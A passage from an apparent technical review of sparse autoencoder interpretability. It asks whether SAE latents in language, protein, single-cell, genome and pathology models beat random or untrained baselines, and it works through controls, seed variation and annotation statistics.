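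An editing score of 0.55 is also only slightly better than the 0.5 that an edit would get for doing nothing. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score 0 on the first part and 1 on the second. In a later layer of Gemma and in a layer of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53 and the baselines 0.48 to 0.52. Those scores may be close only because none of the edits did much.

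Korznikov and colleagues also ran significance tests with three seeds per SAE. The trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and they did significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. SAE training usually gives some advantage on these tests, although it is often small.

### How much a soft-frozen SAE can learn

A minimum cosine of 0.8 allows more learning than it seems to. Let $\mathbf{r}$ be a decoder direction's random start and $\mathbf{f}$ a useful direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. The decoder direction can then move to

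$$\mathbf{d}=0.8\,\mathbf{r}+0.6\,\mathbf{f},$$

which still has a cosine of 0.8 with its start but now has a cosine of 0.6 with $\mathbf{f}$. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 is far beyond chance.

A latent could align exactly with a given direction only if its random starting direction already had a cosine of at least 0.8 with it. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of this for any of the 73,728 latents is below $10^{-315}$. This rules out exact alignment but not the partial alignment in the formula, and the encoder is unconstrained.

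Their tests with stricter limits suggest that this freedom matters. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, the learned part of each direction can be at most 0.31, and the SAE still explains 69% of the variance and scores 0.68 on editing. When the directions have the same kind of random start but cannot move, explained variance falls to 43% and the editing score to 0.56. Sparse probing scores 0.64 with the strict limit and 0.67 with no movement, so it hardly depends on learned decoder directions.

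The soft-frozen SAE is therefore a weak null for the claim that training finds meaningful directions. It is useful for testing the narrower claim that a score requires decoder directions to move far from their starting points.

Korznikov and colleagues included this baseline because they suspect that ordinary SAEs also stay close to their random starts. In one training run, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of the steps, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most decoder directions had barely moved. After 10% of the steps, however, most cosines with the starting directions had fallen to about 0.8, so the directions were still changing after most of the gain in reconstruction.

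### A test with 3,200 known features

Nobody knows the correct list of features for a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues generated data from 3,200 known random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active in each sample. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active per sample, to match the data.

In the more realistic version, the most common directions were active in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

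When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions at a cosine above 0.8. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to identify the directions, so the other SAE types failed because of how they learn. TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where partly random TopK SAEs were also competitive with the trained one.

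The result is a reason to doubt that good reconstruction implies good latents in protein models. Simon and Zou's SAE preserved nearly all of ESM-2-8M's predictive performance, but an SAE could do that and still lack latents for rare domains. Annotation matching is more direct evidence because it tests whether individual latents match each domain.

### A random dictionary for matching medical terms

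Learned directions had a clear advantage in a different task, called symbolic matching in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (Yang, Meng and colleagues, 2026). The task includes finding corresponding entries in two biomedical ontologies, which are structured vocabularies of terms and their relations. One test matches disease terms, and another matches mouse anatomy to human anatomy.

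For each term, the text model Gemma-2-9B reads the name along with information such as its definition and parent terms. An SAE with 131,072 latents converts the result into a list of activations, averaged over the words of the name. Yang and colleagues multiply each latent's activation by

$$\log\frac{N}{1+n_i},$$

where $N$ is the number of terms in the collection and $n_i$ is the number that activate latent $i$. Latents that respond to nearly everything then count for almost nothing. The method ranks the candidates by the cosine between their weighted lists and that of the original term.

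The control replaces the SAE's encoder with the same number of random directions. All the directions share one activation threshold, chosen so that an average of 122.6 are active on a token, compared with 127.8 for the real SAE. Nothing in this random dictionary is learned from data. The scores below are mean reciprocal ranks, in which a correct term counts as 1 in first place, 1/2 in second place, and so on.

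| Task | Trained SAE, weighted | Random dictionary, weighted | Trained SAE, unweighted | Random dictionary, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease terms, validation set | 0.817 | 0.692 | 0.696 | 0.680 |
| Disease terms, training set | 0.815 | 0.711 | 0.736 | 0.693 |
| Mouse to human anatomy | 0.886 | 0.788 | 0.801 | 0.791 |

The trained SAE scores 0.10 to 0.13 higher than the random dictionary with weighting, but only 0.01 to 0.04 higher without it. The gap was much wider in matching mathematical statements between two proof systems, Lean 4 and Metamath, where the trained SAE scored 0.661 and the random dictionary 0.146.

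Before running the control, Yang and colleagues decided they would describe their contribution differently if the random dictionary was within noise of the SAE on at least half of 16 comparisons. The random dictionary was significantly worse on nearly all of them.

Some of the gap may come from the thresholds rather than the directions, because the real SAE has a separate threshold for each latent and the random dictionary has a single threshold for all. The two have the same average number of active latents, but the median for the random dictionary was only 50, and 11% of its latents never activated in the calibration sample. About half of the correct pairs also have identical names, and comparing the text alone scores 0.779 on the validation set of disease terms. The experiment covers biomedical vocabulary in a text model, so it doesn't show that learned directions would also beat random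 ones in a protein model.

### Why the two comparisons came out differently

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Yang and colleagues' random dictionary is most like the frozen encoder, because its activation directions stay fixed. In the Gemma-2-2B experiments, the frozen encoder also scored lower than the trained SAE, by 0.08 on both probing and editing. The near-equal scores came mainly from baselines whose encoders could change during training.

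The tasks also differ in how many useful latents they need. Sparse probing needs only one out of 73,728 to make a broad distinction, such as whether a review is positive, and a large random dictionary has many chances to contain one. Symbolic matching uses all the latents together to pick one term out of 100 for diseases or 3,298 for human anatomy, so a few latents that are useful by chance are not enough.

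The weighting helps the trained SAE because its rare latents can respond to specific concepts. In ten of the other tasks, latents active on more than 1% of ordinary text contributed 56% to 91% of the similarity between correctly matched terms before weighting, and at most 6% afterwards. Nothing causes random directions to separate what all terms share from what is specific to a few, so giving more weight to the rarely active ones helps much less.

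A calculation for ESM-2-8M shows the difference between broad and rare concepts. Suppose the embeddings vary equally in all 320 dimensions, and residues with a given label are shifted by 6 standard deviations along one direction. A latent that points exactly in that direction has an AUC of almost 1. The nearest of 10,240 random directions typically has a cosine of only 0.21 with that direction, which reduces the shift to about 1.3 standard deviations.

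This random latent still has an AUC of 0.81. But if the label covers one residue in a thousand, the latent's ordinary F1 is at most about 0.03, compared with 0.97 for the exact direction. A random dictionary could therefore have a fairly high AUC but an F1 near zero. Like sparse probing, Swiss-Prot matching keeps the best of many latents, but most of its concepts are rare, which should favour learned directions.

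### Variation between training seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same text-model activations in the same order and changed only the seed that sets the initial random weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a pair as shared if it appeared in both pairings with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

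By this rule, two SAEs with 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, and two with about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. In a comparison of nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each SAE occurred in none of the others. Overlap fell as dictionaries grew, and TopK SAEs were less consistent than ReLU SAEs.

Some latents were easy to explain but had no close match in the other SAE, which was trained on the same data. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.865, but its closest match had a similarity of only 0.10.

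Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found higher agreement in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2, and on average a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other SAEs. This figure isn't directly comparable with 42% or 30%, because they required only the decoder directions to match and used a different language model and dictionary size.

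Most latents reappeared either in nearly every SAE or in almost none. The unstable ones, which rarely reappeared, were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and more often responded to fragments of words. Removing unstable latents did little harm to the reconstruction, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Yet the unstable latents of different SAEs spanned similar subspaces, which suggests that each SAE divides the same region of the embedding space differently.

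The shared latents are also evidence that SAE latents don't generally stay near their random starts. If two latents from different seeds each kept a cosine of 0.8 with their starts, and the remaining component of each (length 0.6) pointed towards the same feature, their cosine with each other would be about $0.6\times0.6=0.36$. Latents whose cosine with each other is 0.7 or more must have moved further from their starts.

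Individual latents also take longer to stabilize than benchmark scores do. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. Reconstruction and sparse probing scores came close to the reference's early. But for a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, after 5 million tokens only 2% of latents closely matched one in the reference, and after 50 million only 29% did.

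The number of matched concepts may be stable across seeds even if the latents aren't. For example, one SAE might divide the kinase domain among three latents and another among five different ones, but "protein kinase" would count as matched in both. Simon and Zou trained their 20 SAEs per layer with different settings, so differences among them wouldn't isolate the effect of the seed.

Training SAEs with different seeds shows how much results ordinarily vary, which researchers need to know to judge whether a trained SAE beats a random one. Agreement between seeds doesn't make a latent biologically meaningful, because an SAE on a shuffled ESM-2 might also find the same lysine detector with every seed.

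### A frozen-decoder test for Swiss-Prot concepts

No published protein study appears to have scored a frozen SAE or a random dictionary against Swiss-Prot concepts. Simon and Zou came close, because they scored the embedding dimensions through an SAE with fixed weights. A frozen-decoder test could reuse most of their procedure:

1. Draw 10,240 random decoder directions for one layer of the trained ESM-2-8M, following the spread of its embeddings, and keep them fixed.
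2. Train the encoder on the same protein sequences as the ordinary SAE. Try the same 20 settings and choose among them by the same concept scores.
3. Check that the latents activate and that the SAE explains some variance. One of the frozen-decoder SAEs for Llama-3-8B explained none and scored exactly 0.5 on probing, so it had evidently failed to train. Any SAE would beat a baseline like that.
4. Score every concept with the same search and held-out half as for the ordinary SAE.
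5. Repeat everything with several random draws, train several ordinary SAEs with different seeds, and compare the F1 scores concept by concept.

This test lets the encoder learn, so researchers should also run a version with a frozen encoder. That version takes little compute because the score doesn't use the decoder. Researchers can multiply the embeddings by random directions and set each threshold so that the random latent activates as often as a trained one.

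| Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Far below the trained SAE | Far below | SAE training finds directions that a random draw misses |
| Close to the trained SAE | Far below | A learned encoder is enough to detect the concepts, so the matches are no evidence that the decoder directions are meaningful |
| Close | Close | Almost any large set of sparse directions contains good matches, so the matches are no evidence for SAE training |
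| Far below | Close | The frozen-decoder SAE probably trained badly |

If both frozen versions came close to the trained SAE, the matched concepts would still be evidence about ESM-2, because the model with shuffled weights had no matched concepts. But the trained SAE's lead over the embedding dimensions would be due to the number of directions and how they are thresholded, and researchers could get similar matches without training an SAE.

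Learned directions may well beat random ones for some concepts but not others. In the earlier calculation, a random direction failed for a rare label with a shift of 6 standard deviations. With a shift of 20, the same direction would have an F1 of about 0.77 and count as a match. A random dictionary could therefore match concepts that stand out this strongly, perhaps including some large protein families, while subtler ones would need learned directions. A total count of matched concepts would hide that difference.

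## What do the controls show for gene-expression, genome and tissue-image models?

In protein studies the labels are on residues, so researchers can check whether a latent is active on the labeled residues. In gene-expression models the labels are on genes, and researchers usually test whether a latent's strongest genes overlap with a known gene set. Few studies have measured how often other lists of genes would pass that test.

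### Testing a list of 20 genes

A cell expresses a gene by making RNA copies of it, and single-cell sequencing counts these copies for thousands of genes in each cell. Geneformer and scGPT are transformer networks, each trained on about 30 million such cells. They represent a cell as a sequence of tokens, one per gene. Geneformer orders the genes by how far their expression exceeds its usual level, and scGPT also receives the expression values. An SAE latent has an activation for each gene in each cell.

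Researchers average a latent's activations over cells, keep the 20 genes with the highest averages, and compare this list with thousands of gene sets, such as the genes involved in cell division. Suppose that the background contains $N$ genes, $K$ of which belong to the set. A random draw of $n$ genes then has at least $k$ in common with the set with probability

$$P(X\ge k)=\sum_{i\ge k}\frac{\binom{K}{i}\binom{N-K}{n-i}}{\binom{N}{n}}.$$

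This is the p-value of the one-sided Fisher's exact test, and it depends heavily on the background. As an example, take a latent with four of its 20 top genes in a set of 100:

| Background | Genes | Of these, in the set | Expected overlap | Chance of four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole genome | 20,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.0000027 |
| Genes these cells express | 8,000 | 80 | 0.2 | 0.00004 |
| Genes with similar expression | 2,000 | 60 | 0.6 | 0.0025 |

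A gene that never appears in the data can't reach the top 20, so the whole genome is too broad a background. If the latent favours strongly expressed genes and the gene set is also rich in them, the background in the second row is too broad as well. The overlap is about 900 times as likely to arise by chance against genes of similar expression as against the whole genome.

Studies usually apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction because they test so many sets. With 5,000 sets and a 5% limit on false discoveries, the $r$-th smallest p-value must be at most $r\times0.00001$. The whole-genome p-value passes on its own, and the other two fail.

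But many gene sets are near-copies of each other. Gene Ontology has separate sets for the cell cycle, the mitotic cell cycle and the transitions between its phases, and many genes belong to all of them. A set that would fail alone can pass because the database also contains near-copies of it. If five such sets each had a p-value of 0.00004, all five would pass, because the cut-off for the fifth would be 0.00005.

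Many studies then report the share of latents with at least one significant set. This criterion is lenient because one overlap among thousands is enough, even if the set is very general. The test also compares each list only with a random draw of genes. Genes in the same pathway rise and fall together across cells, so any method that groups genes by expression will produce lists that overlap with known sets, even without a foundation model.

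Researchers can measure these effects by annotating other lists in the same way:

- Random lists with the same expression levels as the latent's genes show how much of the rate comes from expression alone.
- Permuted gene names, with one permutation for all latents, keep the overlaps between latents and between gene sets but break the link between the two. Permuting only among genes of similar expression is stricter, like shuffling residue labels within one amino acid.
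- Lists built from the raw counts, such as a random gene and the 19 genes most correlated with it, show what co-expression achieves without the model.

If half of the lists from raw counts had a significant set, a 52% rate among latents would be no evidence that the model added anything.

### The Geneformer and scGPT atlas

In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Ihor Kendiukhov trained TopK SAEs on every layer of Geneformer and scGPT and tested their latents against five databases. Each SAE had four latents per embedding dimension, with 32 latents active at each gene position. In Geneformer, 43,241 of 82,525 active latents (52.4%) significantly matched at least one set in the databases, compared with 7,595 of 24,527 (31.0%) in scGPT.

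Kendiukhov ran none of the controls just described and doesn't specify the gene background. He also didn't annotate the embedding dimensions or the latents of an untrained model. The rates of 52.4% and 31.0% therefore have no measured chance level.

The paper also does not specify whether the correction was applied to each latent separately or to all latents together. If it was applied separately, at most about 5% of latents with purely random gene lists would be matched to any set. If it was applied jointly, the 5% limit applies to the 336,067 significant latent–set pairs in Geneformer, so about 16,800 of them could be false. In the worst case, each false pair would involve a different latent, and these latents could make up 39% of the annotated ones.

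The difference between the models is also hard to interpret. Kendiukhov suggests that scGPT's lower rate may come from how it encodes expression. But he trained the Geneformer SAEs on K562 cells, a fast-dividing leukaemia line, and the scGPT SAEs on immune, kidney and lung cells. The dictionaries differ in size too, with 4,608 latents per layer for Geneformer and 2,048 for scGPT.

An untrained model would be a useful control here, because it might match annotations better than an untrained protein model does. Geneformer puts the genes that are most overexpressed in a cell at the start of the sequence, so a latent that responded only to early positions would have top genes that K562 cells overexpress, probably including many for cell division. These genes could match several gene sets even though the latent had learned nothing about those sets.

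The vectors that represent genes at the input also need a separate check. Geneformer's annotation rate is highest in layer 0, at 58.6%, and falls to 45.4% in layer 8 before partly recovering. *Multi-Dimensional Spectral Geometry of Biological Knowledge in Single-Cell Transformer Representations* (2026) reports that Geneformer's gene vectors reflect which proteins interact before any layer has processed them. Keeping these vectors and randomising the later layers would show how much of the 52.4% depends on computation inside the network.

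**Comparing 4,608 latents per layer with 50 SVD axes.** Kendiukhov's only comparison with other directions uses singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the perpendicular axes along which the embeddings vary most. He counted a latent as aligned if its decoder direction had a cosine above 0.7 with any of the top 50 axes in its layer. Only 189 of the 82,525 latents were aligned, and he concluded that 99.8% are invisible to SVD.

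Most of this result follows from geometry. For latents at right angles to one another, the squared cosines with any one axis add up to at most 1. Since $0.7^2=0.49$, no more than two such latents can align with the same axis. Geneformer's latents are nearly at right angles on average, with a mean cosine of 0.033 to 0.040, so 50 axes could align with only about 100 of a layer's 4,608 latents, or 2%. Even all 1,152 axes, which together describe every embedding exactly, could align with only about half of the latents.

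Kendiukhov also found significant sets for 52.5% of the unaligned latents and 14.3% of the aligned ones. Both groups are SAE latents, and he did not annotate the SVD axes themselves. A fairer comparison would require annotating all 1,152 axes and all 1,152 embedding dimensions, using both the highest and lowest values of each.

**Tests beyond overlap.** Kendiukhov set single latents to zero to see whether the model uses them. For 50 richly annotated latents in layer 11 of Geneformer, the output changed more at genes in the matching sets than at other genes, by a median factor of 2.36. But the sets match because they contain genes on which the latent is most active, and removing a latent should have the largest effect where it is active. A latent with a meaningless gene list could therefore also pass if it were tested on an arbitrary set containing some of those genes. In scGPT the median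 factor was 0.98, but for that model he had replaced the real expression values with a constant.

Data from outside the model gave a weaker result. Kendiukhov used cells in which researchers had suppressed a transcription factor, a protein that turns other genes on or off, and tested whether the latents that changed were associated with the factor's known targets. He found an association for 3 of 48 factors. SAEs trained on more varied tissue gave 5, none of which were among the original three. If each factor had a 5% chance of passing by luck, we would expect two or three to pass, so these results are barely distinguishable from chance.

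### Single-cell studies with baselines

*Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* compares SAE latents with embedding dimensions in AIDO.Cell, another single-cell model, a comparison the atlas lacks. About 64% of the SAE latents had a significant Gene Ontology set, compared with about 34% of the raw activations. Because these are rates, the SAE's larger dictionary does not directly raise its figure.

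A blog post that appears to describe the same SAE, *SAEs on AIDO.Cell* (2026), gives details that complicate the comparison. The dictionary has 5,120 latents, or eight per embedding dimension, and the length of each gene list depends on how widely the latent's activation is spread. If $F_j$ is the latent's average activation on gene $j$, the list has

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_j F_j^2\big)^2}{\sum_j F_j^4}$$

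genes. A latent that is equally active on 25 genes and zero elsewhere gets a list of 25, which is also about the median. An embedding dimension has a nonzero value on nearly every gene, so the same rule would usually give it a much longer list. Fisher's test has different power for long and short lists, so part of the gap between 64% and 34% may come from list length.

The blog post calls the annotation rate a coarse measure because a latent can count as annotated with a set as general as "cellular process". It therefore also compares units by how specific their most specific significant set is. On this measure, SAE latents did better than raw dimensions, but independent component analysis (ICA) did almost exactly as well as the SAE. ICA finds directions whose values are as statistically independent as possible and, in its standard form, finds no more directions than there are dimensions.

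ICA separates the effect of learned directions from that of a larger dictionary, as an SAE with only 320 latents would in the InterPLM comparison. Learned directions alone seem to explain the gain in specificity. The post reports only specificity for ICA, so ICA's annotation rate could still be lower than 64%.

In *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models*, Kendiukhov (2026) set one latent to zero at a time and recorded which latents in later layers changed. Between 50.9% and 68.5% of the annotated pairs of zeroed and changed latents shared a gene set, depending on the model and the cells. As a control, he shuffled the gene sets among latents of the same layer, and the share fell to between 8.5% and 23.4%.

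But Kendiukhov had chosen the starting latents for their rich annotation, and a latent with many gene sets is likely to share one with almost any other. Shuffling moves these long lists of gene sets to other latents, which makes the null too low. To check this, he drew 20 starting latents at random from the annotated ones in each of two runs. The share of pairs with a common set fell from 52.4% to 21.5% in one run and 26.3% in the other, which is still 2.5 to 3.1 times the chance rate. More than half of the original excess over chance therefore came from the choice of latents.

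The remaining excess may arise simply because a latent in layer 5 that is active on the same genes as one in layer 0 will automatically have the same gene sets. A stricter null would exchange annotations only between latents whose top genes overlap equally with those of the starting latent. The permutation also leaves the annotations themselves unchanged, so it can't show whether 52.4% of latents should have been annotated.

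*Multi-Dimensional Spectral Geometry of Biological Knowledge in Single-Cell Transformer Representations* includes two findings that were not significant under a proper null. The gene vectors of scGPT and Geneformer had a high average cosine of 0.825, but a permutation test of their alignment gave a p-value above 0.3. The other finding came from 264 chains of three genes in which one gene regulates another partly through an intermediate. The intermediate gene seemed to lie between the other two in the embedding space. The analysis had initially compared its position with 0, on a scale from 0 at one outer gene to 1 at the other. An unrelated gene has an average position of 0.5 by symmetry, and the effect was not significant against that value.

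Researchers have compared single-cell models with random-weight versions on other tasks. Microsoft describes an evaluation in which Geneformer and scGPT, used without further training, had to group cells by type despite technical differences between experiments. In some cases they did worse than their untrained versions, or than using the 2,000 most variable genes. This is a good reason to include an untrained baseline, though it doesn't show that the models' latents lack biological content.

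Other single-cell evidence is less quantitative. In *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, an immunologist found SAE concepts easier to interpret than individual neurons. *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?* (2024) reports an SAE with 10,000 latents, of which 5,318 were ever active. Of these, 908 were specific to one cell type and 4,410 were broader. These counts were stable across training seeds, but that doesn't show that the same latents reappear.

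### A prophage latent in Evo 2

Genome models read DNA directly. The developers of Evo 2 reported that one of its SAE latents, f/19746, detects prophages, which are viral genomes inserted into bacterial DNA. *LAMBDA* tested this claim on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 prophages whose positions experts had verified. Its authors, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, scored predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient,

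$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}},$$

where $TP$ and $TN$ are the numbers of true positives and negatives, and $FP$ and $FN$ the false ones. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a random one scores 0 on average.

The latent reached a mean MCC of 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a small neural network trained on Evo 2's embeddings to recognise viral DNA. That is impressive for a single latent, but its performance varied between genomes. In some it was active almost only in prophages, while in others it was noisy or active elsewhere. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Evo 2 may have learned too little about some bacteria, or that it spreads the prophage signal over several latents.

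Post-processing contributes a lot to such scores. Lindsey and colleagues rescaled the signal within each genome, smoothed it, merged nearby regions and removed short ones. For the Evo 2 network, this raised the MCC from 0.439 to 0.680. They tuned the settings for each model, and the main text doesn't mention using separate genomes for this, so the final scores may be slightly too high.

*LAMBDA* compares the latent with a classifier, but not with single embedding dimensions or latents from a random-weight Evo 2. Searching the dimensions would take little compute, because the layer that the company Goodfire used to analyse the model has only 4,096, according to *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering*. If one of them also scored about 0.63 after the same smoothing, finding the signal would not have required the SAE.

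Lindsey and colleagues did use random weights in a simpler test, in which a linear probe classified DNA segments as viral or bacterial. They kept related viral genomes on the same side of the train-test split.

| Model, segments of 8,000 letters | Trained weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| GENERanno | 0.979 | 0.418 |
| Evo 2 | 0.974 | 0.704 |
| Nucleotide Transformer v2 | 0.951 | 0.583 |
| megaDNA | 0.910 | 0.260 |
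| Caduceus | 0.835 | 0.723 |

Training improved every model, but random embeddings already contain a lot of usable information, probably because viral and bacterial DNA differ in their short patterns. Without a random-weight control, an MCC of 0.70 for viral DNA would look like strong evidence of learning. Earlier studies found that random genome models did about as well as trained ones, which Lindsey and colleagues attribute to overly easy benchmarks.

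Four conventional tools did better than both the Evo 2 network and the prophage latent at finding prophages in whole genomes, and three did worse than both. The best, geNomad, combines searches for related sequences with a neural network and scored 0.794. The labels are incomplete, so the genome models and the latent could both score lower for finding real prophages that nobody had annotated. Lindsey and colleagues inspected 305 unlabelled regions that at least two models had flagged, and judged 22 to be likely viruses and another 92 to be possible ones.

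### Equal numbers of candidates for tissue images

Pathology models turn images of stained tissue into vectors, one for each small patch. *A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models* (Vilars, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether units in these models correspond to particular kinds of cells. The benchmark, BioScore, uses tissue sections that have both an image and a map of RNA molecules. It locates each of 52 cell identities, such as plasma cells, by the genes typical of that identity. The SAEs learn only from the images, and BioScore uses the RNA only for scoring.

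Vilars and colleagues gave each SAE eight latents per embedding dimension, so the number of latents ranged from 6,144 to 20,480 across encoders. Because an encoder with more latents has more chances of a good match, they clustered each encoder's latents by decoder direction into 3,000 groups. A group's activation on a patch is its share of the patch's total activation.

The score also penalises groups that follow several identities at once. For a group $g$ and an identity $s$, it is

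$$Q(g,s)=\rho(g,s)-3\,U(g,s),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation across patches and $U$ measures how strongly the group follows other identities beyond what $s$ itself explains. Suppose that a group has a correlation of 0.6 with plasma cells, whose map has a correlation of 0.5 with that of B cells. A correlation of 0.3 between the group and B cells is then expected, and only the excess above 0.3 counts towards $U$. Without the penalty, the 52 identities shared just 34 to 43 different groups, depending on the encoder. With it, they matched 46 to 51. InterPLM's count has no such penalty, so one latent can count as a match for both halves of GlmU.

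The final score averages the best $Q$ for each identity, weighting five classes of cells equally. The correlations for T cells and hormone-producing pancreatic cells show how much individual identities differ.

| Encoder | Training images | SAE latents | BioScore | Correlation, T cells | Correlation, pancreatic hormone cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow | Pathology | 20,480 | 0.371 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
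| H-Optimus-1 | Pathology | 12,288 | 0.369 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| UNI2 | Pathology | 12,288 | 0.361 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Virchow2 | Pathology | 20,480 | 0.356 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| UNI | Pathology | 8,192 | 0.356 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Prov-GigaPath | Pathology | 12,288 | 0.354 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Phikon-v2 | Pathology | 8,192 | 0.331 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| CHIEF | Pathology | 6,144 | 0.299 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| DINOv3-L | Natural images | 8,192 | 0.232 | 0.65 | 0.12 |
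| DINOv2-L | Natural images | 8,192 | 0.223 | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| CLIP | Natural images | 6,144 | 0.214 | 0.52 | 0.06 |

Every pathology model scored above every model trained on natural images. The SAE's training seed made little difference, with standard deviations of 0.003 to 0.014 over five seeds.

Equalising the candidates made little difference. Without grouping, no encoder's score changed by more than 0.008, and the ranking stayed the same. Increasing the dictionary from 4 to 16 latents per dimension raised the average ungrouped score only from 0.309 to 0.322. BioScore counts only the best group for each identity, so additional latents for the same identity don't add to the score, whereas they can raise InterPLM's count of pairs.

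With only 50 groups, the average score dropped to 0.084, but merging unrelated latents would lower the score even if the number of candidates had no effect. Drawing 3,000 single latents at random from each encoder would isolate the effect of the number of candidates.

Vilars and colleagues choose the best group and score it on the same patches, so some selection effect remains for all encoders. Of the 52 identities, 25 are clearly present in only one section. A group that responds only to that section's tissue could therefore correlate fairly well with such an identity, just as a family-wide unit can match a protein domain. The comparison with supervised probes avoids this problem because it uses only the other 27 identities and predicts each section from the rest. The probes had average correlations of 0.33 to 0.54, compared with 0.21 to 0.37 for the best groups, and ranked the encoders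 similarly. As in protein models, the whole embedding contains more information about a concept than its best single unit.

None of the 11 encoders is untrained, but the natural-image models show how well a general vision model does without specialising in pathology. Their average of 0.223 is 64% of the pathology models' average of 0.350. They do about as well as the pathology models for T cells, perhaps because dense clusters of these cells have a distinctive texture. For pancreatic hormone cells, their correlations are at most 0.12, while the pathology models' range from 0.30 to 0.71. Of these two matches, therefore, only the one for pancreatic hormone cells is evidence that a model learned something from pathology images.
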